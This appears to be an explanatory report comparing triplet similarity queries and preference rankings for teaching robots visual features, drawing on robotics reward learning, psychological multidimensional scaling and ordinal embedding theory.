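# Triplet similarity queries and trajectory rankings as ways to teach robots visual features

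## The two questions and what they are meant to teach

A triplet similarity query shows a person three robot behaviours and asks which two are most alike. A trajectory ranking asks the person to put two or more behaviours in order, from most to least preferred. Roboticists use both questions to teach a camera-based robot which aspects of a scene its user cares about. The user answers each question after watching a few short clips, but the two kinds of answer contain different information, and a robot can learn different visual features from each.

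### A mug, a table and a laptop

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced similarity queries about robot trajectories, describes a home robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The arm should carry the owner's favourite mug low, in case it slips. If steam from a hot meal is interfering with the robot's perception, the arm should stay well clear of the table. It should keep a full mug away from the laptop, but it may carry a mug holding only a shot of espresso close to the laptop, which leaves the rest of the table free.

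A trajectory is one complete movement of the robot's arm. The robot records it as a sequence of states, such as joint angles and object positions, or as a sequence of camera images. Images contain far too many numbers for a robot to learn what a person wants from a handful of answers, so a network called a visual encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Whole trajectories have embeddings too. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, used embeddings of up to 128 numbers for each video clip, sound or head movement that their robot could produce.

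A reward function scores behaviour, with higher scores for what the person wants. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the behaviour:

score = w₁ × (distance from the laptop) + w₂ × (height above the table)

The weight w₂ is negative on the day of the favourite mug and positive on the day of the steam. The weights change with the day, the task and the user, but the two features stay the same, so a robot whose embedding already represents both features only has to learn the weights.

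*SIRL* depends on this split between which features matter and how much they matter, and later work keeps it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts with the example of a user who calls out "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and lists the ways a robot's features can be wrong. The set may lack a feature (the laptop), include an irrelevant one (a bowl on the same table), or define one at the wrong level of generality (laptops, when the user means all electronics). Its method uses spoken corrections to fix the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

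The irrelevant feature does the most damage when it predicts the owner's answers. Suppose the laptop was on the left side of the table in every trajectory the owner judged. "Keeps to the right" then predicts the owner's answers as well as "keeps away from the laptop" does. Such a feature is called spurious because it correlates with the answers in the training data even though the owner does not care about it. If someone moves the laptop to the right, a robot that has learned the spurious feature will carry the coffee over the laptop.

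### How the wrong features get in

Engineers usually train visual encoders without asking the user anything. They train the network on an artificial exercise, called a proxy task, and keep the embedding it learns. One common proxy task is to rebuild the image from the embedding. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that this task rewards accuracy on every pixel, so nothing in the training pushes the network to drop the pattern of the tablecloth. Another common task is contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes others apart. The designer decides which images match, and that decision determines what the encoder ignores, which may include something the user needs.

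A third exercise is to track progress towards a finished task. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested an encoder trained this way with a simulated user who wanted two objects pushed to a goal together. When the robot pushed only one object, the score rose because the scene looked more like the finished one, although the user disliked that behaviour. Tian and colleagues attribute the encoder's near-zero success rate to its capturing the objects' distance to the goal but not whether they were grouped.

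Proxy tasks can also teach a robot to represent behaviours as similar when people tell them apart. Dennler and colleagues found that robot gestures for fear and excitement use very similar joint angles. A model trained to reconstruct the motion therefore represents the two gestures similarly, though they mean very different things to a human observer.

Surplus information in visual features measurably harms robot controllers. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on top of 14 popular pre-trained encoders, and the controllers performed poorly when the lighting and tabletop texture changed. The researchers then added a small module that learned from demonstrations which parts of the image to attend to, without changing the encoders. Success in the altered scenes tripled in some cases. The encoders must already have contained the useful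 information, and the other information stored with it caused the trouble. The result also shows that demonstrations can filter out some of the surplus information without any queries.

The obvious alternative is to learn features and reward together from the user's preferences. In direct reward prediction, which the robot papers label RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), one network maps images straight to a score. Training usually assumes that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

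P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the score. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The network adjusts its scores until the observed choices become as probable as possible.

A network trained on choices between trajectories can rely on any feature that helps predict them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each choice between two trajectories conveys at most one bit. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box against a small blue one. A network that looks only at colour makes no training errors, but it may favour the small box when it is later shown a large blue box and a small red one.

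More answers of the same kind do not reliably fix this. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions on 52,326 simulated pairwise preferences, with inputs that contained everything needed to work out the true reward. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The learned reward predicted held-out preferences with 97.6% accuracy, but a robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned the signed difference in position instead of the distance, and it scored the spoon highest when it went past the mouth and behind the head. In a simpler reaching task, the success rates were 10% with the learned reward and 83% with the true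 one. These networks received lists of measurements, not images, so poor vision cannot explain the failures. The data lacked variety, which is even harder to get with few labels.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. The standard example is the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always to the right, so agents learn to run right whether or not the coin is there.

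### What the user sees

In a similarity query, the user sees three trajectories on a screen and picks the two most similar. This is equivalent to picking the odd one out, a common measure of perceived similarity in cognitive science, according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). In the mug scene, a user might pair two trajectories that both stay low and far from the laptop, even though the arm takes visibly different routes. Bobu and colleagues chose three trajectories because "are these two similar?" has no clear answer until the user settles on a threshold, and because people judge relative similarity better than absolute similarity.

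Each answer becomes a training example with an anchor, a positive (the trajectory that should lie near the anchor) and a negative (the one that should lie further off). The training penalty is the triplet loss:

loss = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. The loss is zero once d between the anchor and the negative exceeds d between the anchor and the positive by at least α. Until then, training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away. Either of the two trajectories chosen in a similarity query could be the anchor, so Bobu and colleagues apply the loss twice, once with each as the anchor.

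A ranking query also shows several trajectories, but asks the user to order them from most to least preferred. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models the user as picking the favourite, then the favourite among those left, and so on down the list. A ranking of two trajectories is a pairwise preference, and a ranking of five contains ten pairwise preferences. In an example from *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a robot picks up a bag of crisps, sometimes by squeezing the middle and sometimes by the edges, and a user who wants the crisps whole ranks the edge grip higher.

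Similarity queries are meant to show the designer which differences matter to the user. If the user treats two routes as the same whenever they agree on height and on distance from the laptop, the embedding can leave out the route itself. The answers should hold on both the espresso day and the day of the favourite mug, and other users can build on them. They don't show which behaviour is good, so the designer must still collect preferences to set the weights. A ranking shows which behaviour is better today, but the designer has to infer the features from it.

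Similarity queries might not be entirely free of preference, as Bobu and colleagues concede. When one pair of trajectories is similar in height and another pair is similar in distance from the laptop, the user has to decide which similarity matters more, and their preference for the current task may influence that decision. Some participants in the user study reported this difficulty.

### Two meanings of "triplet"

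Tian and colleagues also used the term "triplet queries" in 2023, but for a different kind of question. A simulated person ranks three videos by preference, and their method, RAPL, fine-tunes an image encoder on the answers. RAPL takes the top-ranked video as the anchor and infers that the second is closer to it than the third is. This report calls that inferred comparison a ranking-derived triplet, because nobody has judged how alike the videos are.

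A constructed example shows why the source matters. Three trajectories each have one rating from 0 to 1 for closeness to the table and another for clearance from the laptop. Today's score is closeness plus twice the clearance.

| Trajectory | Closeness to table | Clearance from laptop | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A user who gives both features equal weight when judging similarity will pair A with C, which differ by only 0.6 on one feature. The same user ranks the trajectories A, B, C, and the triplet derived from that ranking places A nearer to B than to C. The two results differ because the similarity answer measures distance in the features themselves, while the ranking-derived triplet measures distance in how well each trajectory suits the user today. On an espresso day, the score might be closeness minus clearance.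 The ranking then becomes C, A, B and yields a new triplet with C as its anchor, but the similarity answer stays the same.

Tian and colleagues chose preference rankings because they wanted an encoder that captures what affects one user's preferences for one task. Triplets derived from rankings may be enough for that purpose, but they are a weaker basis for features that several tasks or users will share.

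Researchers can also build triplets without asking either question. In 2025, Dennler and colleagues let people browse a library of robot behaviours and noted which ones they tried out and which they passed over. Two behaviours from one group and one from the other made a triplet. Triplet loss works the same way wherever the triplets come from, so readers can't infer much about what users were asked from the fact that a paper used it.

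### Criteria and points of comparison

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2024), Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and proposed four requirements for a good robot representation. Dennler and colleagues later gave these requirements short names.

- Complete: it captures everything the person cares about in the task.
- Minimal: it leaves out what is irrelevant.
- Simple: the person's own features are easy to recover from it, so that teaching takes little time and effort.
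- Explainable: people can inspect and understand it.

The survey turns the first three into a formula. It takes the best linear map from the robot's embedding to the person's features, measures the remaining squared error, and adds a penalty for each number in the embedding. A lower total means a better match. The penalty is only a rough stand-in for relevance, since a short embedding can still use one of its numbers to represent the tablecloth. No one can read a person's features directly, so researchers often test with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the queries from a reward function or features they wrote themselves. That way, they know the right answer in advance.

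These requirements give three points for comparing the questions. The first is what the answers show about features, specifically whether the encoder keeps both height and distance from the laptop and discards information about the tablecloth.

The second concern is the burden on users. The survey finds that closer human supervision of a representation tends to improve the match but always takes more effort. In Tian and colleagues' 2024 experiments on real robots, collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day. Similarity answers can be reused across many tasks, so each task requires less effort. But Dennler and colleagues count them among the proxy tasks that take conscious effort before users can do what they came to do, and suspect that users have little motivation to complete them.

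The third is tolerance of inconsistent answers. Dennler and colleagues (2026) observe that people rank trajectories unreliably when they look alike. Similarity judgements become hard when several important features change at once, and Bobu and colleagues think preference queries have the same problem.

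## What psychology knows about judging three things at a time

Roboticists borrowed the triplet similarity query from psychology, where researchers call it a triad or odd-one-out question. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Psychologists have since used it to study how people compare colours, words, materials and photographs of objects. Their results show how much people's answers can reveal about the features they base them on, and how much each answer depends on which three items the person sees.

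### From known dimensions to unknown ones

Early psychophysicists measured perception one property at a time, for example by asking which of two tones was louder. Torgerson (1950), in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects*, objected that these methods only work if the researcher already knows the relevant dimensions, and often nobody does. An apparently single dimension may be a mixture of several, and the researcher may overlook an important one. An engineer who writes down a robot's features by hand runs the same risks.

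In multidimensional scaling, the researcher asks only how alike the items are overall, places them on a map where similar items lie close together, and infers the dimensions from the map. Davison's *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications* traces the method's literature in psychology to two papers from 1938, one by Richardson and one by Young and Householder.

*Multidimensional Scaling* (Torgerson, 1952) introduced a fully workable procedure based on the complete method of triads. People see three items and report which of two is more like the third, and each item takes a turn as the reference. The calculation first converts the percentages of answers into comparative distances, which are distances minus an unknown constant. It then estimates that constant, and finally determines how many dimensions the distances require and each item's position along them.

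The constant can change the number of dimensions needed to represent the items. Suppose the comparative distances between three items are 1, 2 and 3. If the constant is zero, the two shorter distances add up to the longest, so the items lie on a line. If the constant is 1, the distances become 2, 3 and 4, and the items form a triangle, which needs two dimensions.

Torgerson (1951), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, had already tried the method on stimuli whose dimensions were known. People judged only the overall similarity of colours in two-dimensional sets, and no one named the dimensions. The dimensions the method recovered still agreed very well with the scales of the Munsell system, a standard atlas of colour samples.

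### How order alone produces a map

Torgerson's first step still relied on an assumption about how answers convert into distances. In 1962, Roger Shepard at Bell Laboratories removed that assumption by requiring only that the distances on the map fall in the right order. His colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the idea into a statistical fitting problem in 1964, as Meulman recounts in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*. Researchers call the method non-metric because its input contains no measured distances. According to Meulman, preference rankings were a leading example of the order-only data that motivated this work, so both questions put to robot users produce the kind of data the method was built for.

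Kruskal's procedure runs as follows:

1. List all pairs of items from most alike to least alike.
2. Place the items at arbitrary starting points on a map with a chosen number of dimensions, and measure the distance between each pair.
3. Find the set of numbers that is as close as possible to those distances while following the order in the list.
4. Add up the squared differences between the distances and those numbers. Kruskal called this misfit the stress.
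5. Move the points slightly in the direction that lowers the stress, and return to step 3 until it stops falling.
6. Repeat with different numbers of dimensions, and keep the smallest number that gives an acceptable fit.

Suppose three pairs, listed from most to least alike, have map distances of 1, 3 and 2. The second and third are in the wrong order. The closest numbers in the right order are 1, 2.5 and 2.5, which gives a stress of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In practice researchers also divide by the size of the map, because otherwise shrinking every distance would lower the stress.

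With enough items, the order of the distances between them largely fixes the relative distances. With three items it barely does, but 21 items make 210 pairs, while a flat map of them has only 42 coordinates, so most points can't move far before two distances swap places in the order. Mathematicians have worked out how many answers this takes. The answers can't fix the map's orientation or scale, because turning, flipping or enlarging the map leaves the order unchanged.

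An odd-one-out answer gives less information than the complete list in step 1. If a person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the answer means that A and B are closer to each other than either is to C. It doesn't show whether A or B is closer to C.

Bonnardel, Beniwal and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual color spacing derived from Maximum Likelihood Multidimensional Scaling*, show a better way to use such partial answers than the traditional shortcut. The shortcut gives a pair one point whenever someone picks it as the most similar, and treats the total as its similarity. Two quite different colours can then score highly because they appeared with a third colour that was even further away. Adding respondents does not fix this if everyone sees that pair with the same third colour. The better method treats each answer as a comparison between distances and adjusts the colours' positions to make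 the observed answers as probable as possible. The triplet loss used in robotics also compares distances, so it avoids the shortcut's error.

Bonnardel and colleagues tested the better method on 77 design students in India. Each student judged two sets of 21 colours, one vivid and one pale, using 70 of the 1,330 possible triads per set, chosen so that every pair appeared exactly once. The method recovered an oval of hues for both sets, with only one adjacent pair in the wrong order.

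Some students gave more weight to differences between red and green, and others to differences between blue and yellow. These individual differences were consistent: a student's weighting on one set of colours correlated with their weighting on the other (r = 0.55). They were small compared with the pattern the students shared, but they show that two people can use the same features and still give different answers because they weight the features differently.

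### Why psychologists prefer order to numbers

Triads avoid inconsistent use of a rating scale because people don't have to turn an impression of similarity into a number. When people rate similarity from 1 to 10, one person's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person may use the scale differently by the end of a session.

Triplets can still be hard to judge when the differences are large. Bonnardel and colleagues cite an older observation that colours as far apart as red and green look "entirely different", and that people struggle to compare the sizes of such differences. When all three colours are far apart, people may fall back on learned conventions, such as the colour wheel from art lessons. A robot user who sees three very different trajectories could have similar trouble.

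Triads also take more questions, because the number of possible triads grows with the cube of the number of items, while the number of pairs to rate grows with the square. Bonnardel and colleagues got working maps from a small share of the possible triads, but they did not collect ratings, so their study does not show whether triads work better than ratings.

### Odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects

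The largest test of the method uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a person sees a suit, a flamingo and a car and decides which two are most alike.

A complete set of answers would take 1.06 billion judgements. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the 2020 study by Martin Hebart and colleagues, explains the assumption that made the project feasible, which is that people judge objects on far fewer than 1,854 dimensions. If so, a small fraction of the triplets should be enough to find those dimensions. The study used 1.46 million responses from about 5,000 people, or 0.14% of the total.

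Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, built the model behind this work. It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, each meant to show how strongly the object has some property. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that a person picks objects i and j from a trio i, j, k is

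P(i and j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If a beetle and a bison have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to an abacus, the model predicts that 69% of people will pair the two animals. Training adjusts the numbers to make the observed answers probable, with a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers to zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49, of which a typical object used 14. Many of the 49 dimensions were easy to interpret as categories, functions or visual properties.

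To measure how far people agree, the researchers showed each of 1,000 new triplets to 25 people. On the 614 triplets that kept at least 20 usable answers, the most popular answer drew 67.3% of the choices on average. No model that gives one answer per triplet can beat that figure. The 49-dimension model reached 63.7%, while guessing would give about 33%. The text-derived embeddings that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison reached at most 49.3%.

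*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset has since grown to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. The model now has 66 dimensions and an accuracy of 64.1%, where the highest any model could reach is about 68%. It therefore achieves nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses the 66-dimension model as a benchmark for its own method. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same approach to materials instead of objects, and found 36 dimensions in more than 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs.

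Tripling the data did not raise overall accuracy, but it did sharpen finer distinctions. Plants and the colour green, which had shared one dimension, separated into two, and predictions of similarity within categories, such as between one animal and another, improved in seven of eight comparison datasets. Distinguishing between similar things takes many more answers than building a coarse map. This could be a problem for robotics, where every item may be a video of the same arm crossing the same table.

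Hebart and colleagues also repeated some triplets to the same person, and the ceiling for those answers was 86.3%. They treat this as an upper limit because each repeat came only 16 to 20 questions after the original. Even so, the 18-point gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than carelessness. A model of the average person omits these differences, which a robot with one owner may need to learn.

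Small sets of items need far fewer answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used 3,600 judgements to place 30 words on a three-dimensional map. The question was easier, since people only chose which of two words was closer to a third. The map predicted 75% of held-out answers, the same rate at which people agreed with one another.

### Retraining image networks on human similarity

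An image network can answer odd-one-out questions too. A researcher gives it three photographs, finds the two whose embeddings are closest, and counts the third as the network's odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tested networks this way on the THINGS triplets. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. Most of the unmodified networks matched people poorly, but a learned linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in the embedding, could close much of the gap. The embeddings already contained much of the information people use, but gave it the wrong weight. Tsagkas and colleagues' robot controllers had a similar problem with surplus information in their embeddings.

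Fitting a network to human answers can damage its other abilities. *Improving Neural Network Representations Using Human Similarity Judgments* (2023) found that a simple transformation fitted this way disturbed the distances between closely related images and lowered performance on other tasks. A version that preserved those distances improved learning from a few examples and detection of unusual images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) retrained the networks themselves, with guidance from a teacher network that had been trained to imitate human judgements. The retrained networks matched human judgements more closely and performed better on images unlike their training data.

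Closer agreement with human judgements does not always make a network more useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues' review cites evidence that networks that are better at recognizing objects often agree less with people. It also describes a U-shaped pattern, in which networks with very high or very low agreement learned new tasks from a few examples better than those in between. A better score on similarity queries therefore doesn't prove that an encoder is more useful, and a robot designer should also check that training has not erased small differences that no query tested.

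Accuracy on held-out answers may also fail to identify the network whose representation produced them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by fitting a linear transformation to each of a range of networks on the THINGS data. According to its subtitle, the best-fitting model may not be the right one. If the transformation is flexible enough, a network that represents objects quite differently can still predict the answers.

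### The objection from context

In all these maps, the similarity of two items is fixed. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that it changes with the other items on view. He observed that the feature "real" is useless for telling real animals apart, but becomes informative once the set includes a centaur or a mermaid. Under what he called the diagnosticity principle, people give extra weight to the features that divide the set into groups.

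*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) describes the main experiment. Fifty people saw a neutral face above three others and chose the one most like it. Two of the three were always the same, one frowning and one smiling. The third face smiled for half the participants and frowned for the rest. The share choosing the original frowning face was 32 percentage points higher when the third face smiled, and the share choosing the original smiling face was 38 points higher when the third face frowned. Tversky and Itamar Gati found smaller shifts, of about 12 points, with country names.

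Medin, Goldstone and Markman proposed a simpler explanation in 1995. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is more like a frown and the other half think it is more like a smile, regardless of the other options. With one frown and two smiles, the frown gets 50% of the choices and the smiles share the rest. With two frowns and one smile, each frown gets about 25%. The original frown's share falls by about 25 percentage points, although nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Economists call this substitution.

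Rankings can separate the two explanations. The extra face should alter whether people rank the original frown above the original smile if context changes similarity, but not if the choices merely split. Evers and Lakens repeated both of Tversky's studies with larger samples, asking people to choose first and then rank. The figures below are shifts in percentage points, and negative numbers are shifts against Tversky's prediction.

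| Items and participants | Shifts in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, 202 online workers | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Countries, 198 Dutch students | 5.6 and 9.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, 201 online workers | 1.2 and 7.4 | 1.2 |

Taken together, the choices showed a small effect in the direction Tversky predicted, and the rankings showed no effect distinguishable from zero. Evers and Lakens suggest that the exception, in the second row, may be a false positive, or that context matters only when people can see the relevant features directly, as they can with faces but not with the names of countries. The second possibility is the more worrying one for roboticists, because a robot user also judges features on a screen.

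Many apparent context effects are consistent with a fixed map. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, but not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The similarity of tomato and milk can be the same in both trios. The choice formula compares the three pairs within each trio, and tomato and milk are the most similar pair in the first but less similar than milk and wine in the second.

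The map fails when the third item changes which feature the person attends to. A user might compare four robot trajectories, A to D, three at a time. When shown A, B and C, the user looks at height and judges A more similar to B than to C. When shown A, C and D, the user looks at distance from the laptop and judges A more similar to C than to D. When shown A, B and D, the user looks at speed and judges A more similar to D than to B. No map can satisfy all three answers. Repeating a question may not expose the problem, because the user may attend to the same feature each time, so the designer has to look for such contradictions across different trios.

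In the THINGS results, a fixed map comes within about four points of the ceiling, which leaves little room for context effects that the map can't express. But those results come from pooled answers about very varied objects, so they don't rule out larger effects when one person judges a handful of similar movements.

A more basic objection is that "alike" has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) accepts that similarity explains little unless the respects can be specified, but argues that comparing two things helps to select those respects. That makes similarity less arbitrary than the objection implies, but it also means the items influence which features people use.

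Researchers can respond by naming the respect in the question, for example "which two treat the laptop most alike?" This removes the ambiguity, but it requires the designer to know already that the laptop matters, a requirement Torgerson wanted to avoid. Alternatively, researchers can leave the question open and vary the third item widely, so that different respects become relevant. Hebart and colleagues argue that using a broad set of objects measures similarity independently of any one context, while using a narrower set, such as only animals, measures it within a chosen context. For a robot, the选择 of clips sets the context in the same way. If the trajectories differ only in height and speed, the user's answers can't show that the user cares about the laptop.

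### From photographs to robot motion

The method's logic does not depend on the kind of item, so order judgements can place videos on a map just as they place colours, and users can compare movements without giving numerical ratings. The map's arbitrary orientation matters little for a reward function that is a weighted sum, because rotating the weights with the map gives the same scores. But the arbitrary orientation makes the embedding harder to inspect. Zheng and colleagues got readable dimensions by ruling out negative values and penalising unneeded ones, and the triplet loss imposes neither condition.

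Classical scaling and the THINGS model, however, store a separate position for each item and cannot place new ones. A robot's encoder must compute embeddings for trajectories nobody has seen, so it has to learn which features of the camera images determined the user's answers. Even if it maps the judged trajectories accurately, it may be relying on a spurious feature.

The amount of data also differs greatly. The THINGS model draws on about 7,600 judgements per object from thousands of people, and no robot owner will answer that many questions about a coffee run. Pooling answers across users would help if people see robot motion in much the same way. Bonnardel and colleagues found that people largely agree about colours, but repeated judgements in THINGS suggest that they differ substantially over objects. Neither result shows whether people agree about movements.

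Finally, a person can look back and forth between three photographs, but a movement unfolds over several seconds, so the user has to remember the first clip while watching the third. In Bonnardel and colleagues' study, students spent about 13 to 17 seconds on each colour triad. Playing three five-second clips in turn would take about that long, before any time spent comparing them. Two clips may also match at the start and differ at the end, so the user must decide which part counts.

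## What the answers can determine mathematically

Psychologists were making maps from similarity judgements decades before anyone proved what such judgements can determine. Mathematicians have since worked out which parts of a map the answers determine, how many answers are needed, and when preferences alone are enough. All of these results assume a model of how a person answers.

### Models of how a person answers

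An answer model gives the probability of each possible response. It assumes that people usually answer correctly when the difference is large and nearly at random when it is small. In the simplest similarity question, the person sees a reference trajectory A and says whether B or C is more like it. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, use this model as their main example:

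P(B is nearer to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(D_AB − D_AC))

D_AB is the squared distance between A and B in the person's own features. The exact curve matters little for much of the theory. For example, *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) allows any symmetric curve that depends only on the difference between the two squared distances.

An odd-one-out question has three possible answers, one for each pair. A distance-based model for it is

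P(A and B) = exp(−D_AB) / (exp(−D_AB) + exp(−D_AC) + exp(−D_BC))

This has the same form as the formula Zheng and colleagues fitted to photographs, with the negative squared distance in place of their similarity score.

For a preference between two trajectories, researchers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula given earlier for direct reward prediction. It follows the same curve as the first formula here, with scores in place of squared distances. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks, best first, and multiplying their probabilities. For three trajectories:

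P(A, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))) × exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))

In the earlier coffee example, the three trajectories scored 3.0, 2.0 and 1.8. Under this model, the user gives the correct order 33% of the time (0.60 × 0.55), while a random guess would be right 17% of the time.

The similarity models depend on the distance between every pair of trajectories, while the preference models depend on one score per trajectory. Ten trajectories have 45 distances between them but only 10 scores.

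### Counting the possible answers

A question with N possible answers yields at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two do you prefer? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of two is more like the reference? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which two of three are most alike? | 3 | 1.58 bits |
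| Rank three from best to worst | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Rank five from best to worst | 120 | 6.91 bits |

By this count, ranking three trajectories yields one bit more than picking the odd one out. This is only an upper limit, because the count measures how unpredictable an answer can be, and some of that unpredictability may come from guessing. The count also doesn't show whether the information concerns the features the designer wants to learn about.

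### A worked example

Three new trajectories have ratings for height, distance from the laptop and brightness of the background.

| Trajectory | Height | Laptop distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The user does not care about brightness, but the robot's encoder still represents it. The two therefore disagree about which trajectories are close together.

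| Pair | Distance for the user | Distance for the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.70 | 1.14 |

The user pairs A with B, but the encoder places A nearest to C. The triplet loss with A as the anchor is 0.82 − 0.64 + α = 0.18 + α, so training changes the encoder until B is nearer to A than C is. This one similarity answer exposes brightness as a spurious feature without the user having to mention it.

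Now suppose today's only instruction is to stay low. All three trajectories have a height of 0.2, so their scores tie. If the designer requires a ranking, the user has to guess, and all six orders are equally likely. The answer has the full 2.58 bits of unpredictability but contains no information about laptop distance or brightness.

If today's task is instead to stay away from the laptop, the user ranks trajectory A first, B second and C third. Suppose the robot's score is laptop distance plus w times brightness. The score puts A above B only if w is below 0.11, and B above C only if w is above −0.78. This ranking limits the influence of brightness in both directions, so rankings can reveal a good deal about features that affect today's reward.

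The similarity answer also fits more than one encoder. The encoder can satisfy it by shrinking brightness slightly, or by keeping brightness in full and stretching laptop distance by 14%. Removing brightness takes many answers about trios in which brightness and the important features vary separately. A similarity answer can also be as uninformative as a tied ranking. If three trajectories match in height and laptop distance and differ only in brightness, the user can only guess which two are most alike.

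### What a complete set of answers fixes

Suppose a person has answered every possible triplet question without error. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) calls a change to the map a similarity transformation if it leaves all of these answers the same. Such a change can be any combination of rotating, reflecting, shifting and evenly rescaling the map.

Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that a complete set of distance comparisons determines how items are arranged, up to shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole arrangement. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) gave the first formal proof, for a large set of items and for comparisons between the distances of any two pairs. Arias-Castro's paper also covered comparisons that share a reference item, as triplets do.

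Roger Shepard's original argument, which Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retell in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, shows why so little freedom remains. It imagines so many items that they fill the whole space:

1. Suppose two maps of the same items agree on every triplet.
2. Items equally far from a reference item on one map must then be equally far from it on the other, so each sphere on one map corresponds to a sphere on the other.
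3. Only two kinds of transformation turn every sphere into a sphere. One is a similarity transformation. The other also involves an inversion, which turns space inside out around a sphere.
4. An inversion changes the order of some distances, so the two maps can differ only by a similarity transformation.

Arias-Castro and colleagues proved the same conclusion under a weaker condition, which requires only that the items fill some small region. With finitely many items, each point on the map can still move slightly without changing any answer. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) proves the best possible bounds on how far the points can move in one-dimensional maps, but has only computer experiments for higher dimensions.

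Many encoders rescale every embedding to length one, which places all trajectories on the surface of a sphere. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) proved that, as the number of items grows, complete triplets also determine the items' positions on a sphere, up to rotation and reflection. Shifting and scaling are ruled out because the sphere's size and position are fixed.

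Errors can even add information, because a designer who knows the curve that relates distances to errors can use the share of people who give each answer to calculate how much two squared distances differ. Jain and colleagues show that these differences determine the squared distances except for one unknown constant added to all of them, much like the constant in Torgerson's method. They also prove that only one value of the constant is consistent with a map in d dimensions if there are more than d + 2 items, so the answers then determine the map's scale as well.

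A complete ranking determines the order of the rewards but not their sizes, since adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. If the person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, repeated answers also determine the gaps between rewards. For example, a person who prefers one trajectory to another 73% of the time gives it a reward about one unit higher.

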